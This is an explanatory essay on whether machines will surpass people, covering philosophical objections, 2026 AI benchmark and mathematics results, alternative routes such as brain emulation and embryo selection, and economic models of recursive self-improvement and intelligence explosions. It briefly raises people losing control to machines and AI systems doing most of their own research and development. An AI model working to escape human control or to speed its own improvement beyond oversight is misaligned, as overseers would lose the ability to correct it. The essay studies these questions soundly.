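J. R. Lucas, a philosopher, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, tried to show that no program could match a human mind. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. They argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be such a system, whereas a computer program is one. The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, which a machine can also prove. To know that the statement itself is true, mathematicians would have to be certain that a system as complicated as their own reasoning contains no contradiction.

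Penrose also suggested that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Even if he is right, that does not mean machines must be worse than people at finding proofs, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will have intelligence like a person's. They reason that the brain is a complex system whose parts keep changing the way they interact, that mathematicians cannot model such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

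Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak where it assumes that engineers must model the brain to match its abilities. Deep Blue's designers beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would be unable to handle the endless variety of human conversation, but language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. Their argument does give good reason to expect that even a superintelligence would predict economies and societies badly.

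### Objections about whether machines have minds

John Searle's argument is the best known in this debate, but it hardly bears on ability. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols, copies out the answers the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Since the person follows the rules without understanding a word of Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

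Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and room. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Either way, the room gives good answers, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that it does. A machine that designed better chips than any engineer would still design them if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

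In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the University of Edinburgh philosopher Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. In her view, the word reduces people to performers of tasks and hides what they care about in being human. She agrees that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and need better control, but thinks people can say so without calling the systems superhuman.

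She is right that solving problems better than people is not the same as being more than human. "Superintelligent" means only the first, and a machine could be superintelligent even if it were, in her phrase, "dark inside". Whether machines have minds matters greatly in deciding whether to welcome them as successors, but people could lose control even to a machine that felt nothing.

### What AI could do by December 2026

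During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, about whether loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups that the proof-checking language Lean can verify. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Outside mathematics, AI agents found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the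 Linux kernel.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored low, despite its success in mathematics. OpenAI found that the official test setup discarded the model's reasoning between moves, and that the score tripled with two settings that let the model keep and condense its earlier work.

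In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two setups. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent with an adapted setup.

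The gap between the setups shows how much a score can depend on memory, which people bring to a test as a matter of course. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, accepts that the September result was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he denies that the result proves AGI and expects many failures in open-ended, real-world tasks, where a machine cannot easily check its answers.

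Kelly and colleagues looked for failures in simple tasks. Their 544 questions come in 136 families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on every question six times. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to about 86 percent.

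These figures cover only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, from families whose original question at least three of four people had solved. Even on this selection, a single person answered 90.8 percent correctly, fewer than the best models on one try. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row. If a person had a 90.8 percent chance on each of four variants and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all four right even once would be only 68 percent.

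The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the totals. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reveals consistent weaknesses in current models. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the families, but it passed 92.4 percent because it kept failing the same few questions.

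### How much of the claim is already met

The first claim in the familiar picture is that machines can exceed human intelligence. They already do so on a growing number of intellectual tasks, including some of the hardest that people have ever attempted. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires exceeding people in virtually all domains, which no system has done. Speed is the clearest advantage so far, since current models can take in several books in seconds. The new proofs are the best evidence of higher-quality thinking, though it's hard to tell whether they reflect greater mathematical ability or just speed and persistence.

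No objection is a good reason to think the remaining gaps are permanent. Counting mugs is not a deeper problem than the Riemann hypothesis, and the best models already count fairly well. But confidence that the gaps will close is based on recent progress, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

Because their abilities are so uneven, machines will probably never pass through a stage at which they equal people at every task. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because by the time its weakest skills reach the human level, its strongest will be far beyond it. A machine could therefore be dangerous long before it met the definition of superintelligence. For example, an agent that miscounts the keys on a ring would still be a threat if it found security flaws faster than people could repair them.

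Uneven ability matters more for machines that would have to manage without people. If a machine gets each step of a job right 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and nothing catches them, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. Somebody has to notice the mistakes in the other 87 percent of attempts, and a machine repairing a power station would also need to see well.

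## Why artificial intelligence is expected before enhanced or uploaded people

The second claim in the familiar picture is that AI will surpass human intelligence before enhanced or uploaded people do. Of Vinge's four routes, only the intelligent computer is AI in the ordinary sense. The other three (large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain) start with people. Later writers usually add *whole brain emulation*, in which engineers scan a brain and build a computer model that works the same way. This is what most people mean by uploading.

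Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than creating AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and engineers could build on the result. AI researchers would first have to understand what people are and then build all of it into machines. He proposed chess tournaments for human-computer teams, and software that would let a group work almost as a single organism. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to the singularity first.

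His argument wrongly assumed that AI researchers would need to understand the mind first. In machine learning, programmers write a training procedure that adjusts a model's parameters until the model performs well. Language models could write sentences before anyone had explained how people understand them. The internet did turn out to be important, but mainly as a source of training text. AI developers can also discard a failed model and start again, which surgeons and geneticists cannot do with a person.

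### Extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more general reason to expect AI to pull ahead. He calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it and the improved method yields more intelligent systems. His argument has three premises:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
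3. Extending the method will produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

The second and third premises follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the model for longer. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Chalmers observes that if people have better sex, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses", though he allows that genetic engineering might change this.

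Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either. Making a model of a brain more accurate only makes it a better copy of the same mind. To get beyond the human level, engineers would have to run the emulation faster, run many copies together, or alter it. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably still help researchers find an extendible method.

In 2010, Chalmers found implausible the objection that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, with no easy path to anything better. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have made it even less plausible. Chalmers's argument did not depend on AI arriving early, since he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

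### The routes compared

Extendibility depends partly on speed. A method that takes 25 years to show a result could make less progress overall than one that takes three months, even if each round of the slower method achieved more.

| Route | Time for one round of improvement | How far it could go | Copying the result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A human generation, about 25 years | Roughly 11.5 IQ points in the first round, on favourable assumptions | Impossible for a developed mind, since every child must learn afresh | Possible, with weak predictions of intelligence |
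| Brain implants | Years of surgery and trials | Limited by the biological brain | Easy for the device, impossible for the person | Medical use, mainly for people with paralysis |
| Brain emulation | Unknown, but fast once a working emulation exists | Human level at first, then further through speed and alteration | As easy as copying any program | Complete wiring maps of a fruit fly, but no faithful emulation |
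| Machine learning | Weeks to months | No known limit near the human level | As easy as copying any program | Already superhuman at many intellectual tasks |

The table leaves out networks because they don't improve in separate rounds, and any intelligence they add comes from the people and programs connected to them.

### Embryo selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) modelled what parents could gain by choosing among embryos. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads each one's DNA, and a doctor implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. If those differences follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about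 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). That would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 78th percentile.

Each additional embryo adds less. The best of a hundred is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 18.8 points, which is only seven points more than the best of ten. These figures also assume that the test detects every relevant genetic difference. An online cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points, using the common DNA variants that geneticists could measure in 2016 and 2017. Real predictors detect only part of that variation.

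Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, which is only about two generations. They also considered a faster method, *iterated embryo selection*, in which technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. This would fit several generations into a few years and might raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations.

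The main obstacle is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Even if this became possible in 2030, the last embryo in the series would still have to grow up, and the first adults would start research careers in the 2050s. They might be cleverer than anyone alive today, but AI developers would have had more than twenty years to improve their machines.

### Brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, and would probably make one up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was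 none.

To emulate a brain, researchers need to record its activity, map its structure, and run a model that can sense and act through a real or virtual body. Mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map, or *connectome*, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

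People soon posted videos in which the fly's "brain" played video games. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The program behind the best-known video had learned a single track of the game and made little use of its visual input. A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model without those details, giving every neuron the same settings and scaling all the connections by one constant. The model still showed simple behaviours when they activated its sugar-sensing neurons.

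Brain emulation is held back more by gaps in knowledge of the brain than by computing power. In 2025, the Allen Institute and its partners simulated a whole mouse cortex in detail on the Fugaku supercomputer. But nobody has recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers have little to check such models against. They also don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Hormones, supporting cells and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits may all be necessary.

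The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the mapped fly brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Their short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, but mapping the wiring alone would still cost $86 billion. It suggests that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within a decade, and puts a serious attempt at the human brain a decade or more away.

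AI could shorten the wait for brain emulation. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse brain in which imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. Most of the cost is therefore for tracing and checking, which AI does increasingly well. But emulation is less likely to come first if much of its progress depends on progress in AI.

An emulated person would be a formidable competitor. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes such a person as very powerful, because it could think fast and modify itself, and as cut off from the rest of humanity. The essay still classes the emulation as a more or less aligned AI, since it would begin with a human being's values. Once the first emulation existed, it could be copied in minutes, like a machine, but there is no quick way to produce the first one.

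### Brain implants

In 1993, Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. Implants have since proved useful at much lower rates. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford turned the attempted speech of a woman with a degenerative disease into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. That is about six bits per second if each letter of English carries roughly one bit, as Claude Shannon estimated. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis, used an implant to produce a synthetic voice, with almost no delay, for a man who could no longer speak clearly. Listeners understood nearly 60 percent of the words.

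These devices restore abilities that most people have, and they mainly send signals out of the brain. Enhancement would probably also require sending a lot of information into it. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would take over a path the eyes already use. He thought adding a new high-bandwidth path would be vastly harder, and suggested that the brain might have to grow around the electrodes, starting in the embryo.

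Drugs and brain stimulation are simpler ways to enhance people, but neither is likely to take anyone far beyond the human range. Roden mentions modafinil, which some people take to improve learning and working memory, and magnetic stimulation, which might one day make learning easier.

### Is AI really the dominant route?

Most philosophical literature on enhancement focuses on altering people. Bostrom's essays on becoming posthuman, Agar's case against radical enhancement and Buchanan's defence of enhancement concern whether people should change themselves, so they concentrate on drugs, genes and implants. This focus is poor evidence about which technology will arrive first. Bostrom himself devoted most of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to machines, whose ultimate potential he considered far greater than that of biological brains.

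Roden leaves open which technology would produce posthumans, noting that Vinge's argument applies to any extendible technology. This is sensible for a claim about what could happen over an unlimited future. But for the next few decades, the evidence strongly favours AI, because no method of changing people combines short rounds of improvement with results that can be copied.

The more serious challenge comes from people who expect humans to merge with machines rather than race against them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) forecast that this would happen partly through tiny devices in the brain. On this view, every advance in AI is also an advance in human intelligence, because a person connected to a machine can do whatever the machine can and also brings human judgement. The pair should therefore never fall behind the machine alone.

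Chess was an early test of teams of people and computers. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played another grandmaster in a match where both could consult computers, much as Vinge had proposed. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at managing their programs. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now mostly adds delay and error, since overruling the program usually makes the move worse.

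A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how the delay arises. Suppose that a machine does a share *p* of a job and works *s* times as fast as a person, who does the rest:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a machine works 1,000 times as fast as a person but does only 90 percent of a job, leaving the rest to the person, the pair finishes 9.9 times as fast as the person would alone. A machine that does the whole job finishes 1,000 times as fast. Making the machine even faster hardly helps the pair, because the person's share already takes nearly all the time.

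A better implant could reduce the delay caused by typing and reading, but Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that most of the delay has other causes. They estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but make deliberate choices at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing or playing a video game. If they are right, a person with a faster connection would still make decisions at the old speed.

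Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about brains in general. He expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biology limits a brain's speed and perhaps its structure. After that, he expects people to replace the core or design wholly new systems. He also counts a person with a computer implant as partly artificial, so a successful merger would be a kind of AI under his definitions. Kurzweil's forecast is compatible with much of this, because he expected the nonbiological part of the merged mind to become far larger than the biological part.

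Defenders of merger can reply that people need not take part in every step. In the example above, if the person's share of the work fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the pair would work about 500 times as fast as a person alone, which may be fast enough to compete. But the machine would be doing 99.9 percent of the work, and the person would have authority over it, as a company's owner has over its engineers, but not greater ability.

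## Whether machines that design machines would leave people far behind

AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that develop them, so people no longer do all the work of improving AI. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up without more human effort. Self-improvement might not lead to an explosion, because each discovery may make the next harder to find.

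### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, that those machines could design better ones still, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first step is plausible, because if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. But Good gives no reason why the improvements should stay large. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and so on, and none ever reaches 120 even though each designs a better one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also object to Good that diminishing returns or a bottleneck may prevent an explosion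 even when machines can do all the research.

Chalmers's version of 2010 uses three labels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as a typical human, *AI+* is more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows, adding to every step the condition that no defeater gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long.
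2. AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a war or a decision to halt the research. Roughly, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers argues that extendible methods would lead from AI to AI+. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence doubles in about seven generations and grows a thousandfold in about 73. Chalmers thought the gains would probably grow from one generation to the next. He wrote that even among humans, a fairly small difference in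 design ability, like that between Alan Turing and an average person, determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the Turing example is poor evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines, because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also argues that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the assumption of proportionality with very little support. The assumption also ignores time. If each generation took twice as long to design as the last, intelligence could grow by 10 percent every generation while its growth per year fell almost to nothing.

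### A growth model with two outcomes

Economists have models of innovation that do include time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply one of them to AI. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their model uses these quantities:

- *A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it does with a fixed amount of computing power.
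- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ.
- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. With the same research effort, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.
- *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed.

Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research effort, since the same computers can run more or better researchers. The model assumes that doubling *A* doubles the effort. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β, which gives:

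growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times as large.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 1.7 months | 35 months | Infinitely many doublings by month 46 |
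| 0 | Same as the last | 6 months | 60 months | Six months each, without end |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 21 months | 121 months | Ever slower doublings, without end |

The 46 months is the sum of the series 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + …, which equals 6 / (1 − 0.87). Nothing real can double infinitely many times in under four years, so the model must fail before then.

People could fall far behind in any of these cases. Even with λ − β at −0.2, *A* grows a thousandfold in about ten years. An explosion would mainly give people less time to react. How much room there is for improvement matters more, but the formula can't be used to estimate it because it contains no upper limit.

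Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He compares the model with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but fails later when something runs short. He also shows that the infinity depends partly on the choice of formula. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A* rather than a power of *A*, the number of digits in *A* doubles at regular intervals. *A* then grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

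Ord's main point is that *A* cannot become infinite by any date if *generation time*, the time from one AI system to its successor, has a fixed minimum. This holds however large each improvement is. In the +0.2 case, the twenty-fifth doubling would take less than a week, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how far they can take this.

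Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures how much further improvement one improvement leads to in the next round of development. Gains amplify themselves if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much research people and machines do. Burtsev also shows that fast progress does not by itself prove self-amplification, since a company can progress quickly just by spending more. Self-amplification may also be temporary, because the number falls as discoveries become harder.

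Another weakness of the model is that *A* is not really intelligence. Ord says that a model in which better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run describes a "labour explosion". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If he is right, having more AI researchers may not make up for the lack of better ones. But the model could also be too cautious, because software that produced better researchers might raise research output by more than the model assumes.

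### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. He gives five reasons:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence needs seven and a half months for its first doubling, but it has risen a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, when it becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts such growth must do more than show that it is possible.
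2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to less than one.
3. One bottleneck can hold back the whole process, just as a slow human partner holds back a fast machine under Amdahl's law.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
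5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also gives an example of this kind of forecast failing badly. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

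Good evidence supports the claim that ideas become harder to find, but this does not rule out an explosion. The growth model already includes diminishing returns, as β. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's earlier estimates for three fields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of *A* makes ideas about twice as hard to find. But it also doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research 2.6 times as fast, so the growth rate still rises by 31 percent. Drug research had no such feedback, because new drugs did not increase the number of researchers.

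If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, these figures imply that AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that now takes a year would then take five weeks. The same figures imply that progress would become infinitely fast only about two months later, which is impossible and a reason not to trust them that far.

The estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, progress still accelerates, but it takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. The ratio is also uncertain. Its central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent ranges extend below 1, where progress slows down.

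Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is strongest if the list of tasks that machines cannot do stays fixed. If machines do 90 percent of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, and if they do 99 percent, it can become at most a hundred times as fast. The limit keeps rising if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks. Physical limits will eventually end any growth, but that could happen far above the human level.

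On the slow growth of intelligence, Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure that has grown exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now has one. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so on this measure performance has at least kept pace. But the tasks come mostly from software and AI research, so the time horizon is weak evidence of how well AI would do in a chemistry laboratory.

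### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes *compute*, or computing power. A company can copy a program in minutes, but building new chips and data centres takes years. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's systems. These AI researchers would all have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments.

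The effect depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with a lot of time can design their tests more carefully, or use small models to learn what would happen in large ones. Economists measure such trade-offs with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

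In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

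They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments may need to grow with leading models, so the relevant measure may be how many experiments near the size of its largest model a company can afford. By that measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

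The data are too weak to choose between the two results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs used 10 percent. The two estimates may define research differently, but a method that assumes a constant ratio cannot give a reliable answer when estimates for one company in one year differ this much.

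Growth in compute may also have inflated estimates of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better training algorithms cut the compute needed for small models by a factor of 1.5 a year, but by a factor of 2.5 for the largest ones. Some improvements therefore help companies much more if they keep building larger models. If compute stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than it has so far.

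Tadepalli studies the compute used to run AI systems that do research, leaving experiments aside. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough.

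Tadepalli measures capability and efficiency each as a return to research, which must be above 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The second is close to 1 because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. When he drew 200,000 sets of values from the published ranges, 49 percent of them produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure would probably be lower if the model also allowed for a shortage of experiments.

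Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. But this is an average over the period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

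### What AI now contributes to AI research

The figures companies publish most often are about code. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

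An increase in code does not mean an equal increase in progress. Thomas Kwa points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the output of useful code only up to a limit. If other work had taken half of the engineers' time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that other work is not a strict bottleneck or that many of the extra lines are of little value. Surveying staff is not a much better way to measure progress. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating such effects.

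Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The share also doesn't measure the speed of progress, because the tasks that still need people may limit how fast research progresses.

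At OpenAI, the clearest sign is how the company uses its compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI presumably found the results useful, but the share may have been tiny to begin with, and compute use doesn't measure results. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

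According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports that its staff use AI to some degree in nearly all coding, technical design and work on research ideas. But wide use does not prove that AI makes research faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI made software engineers less productive. The tools have improved since then. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though these figures are their own estimates.

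AI models get mixed results on tests of research skill. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

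Invention is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which researchers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found in 2026 that AI was weak at judging what was worth doing and at carrying it out. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

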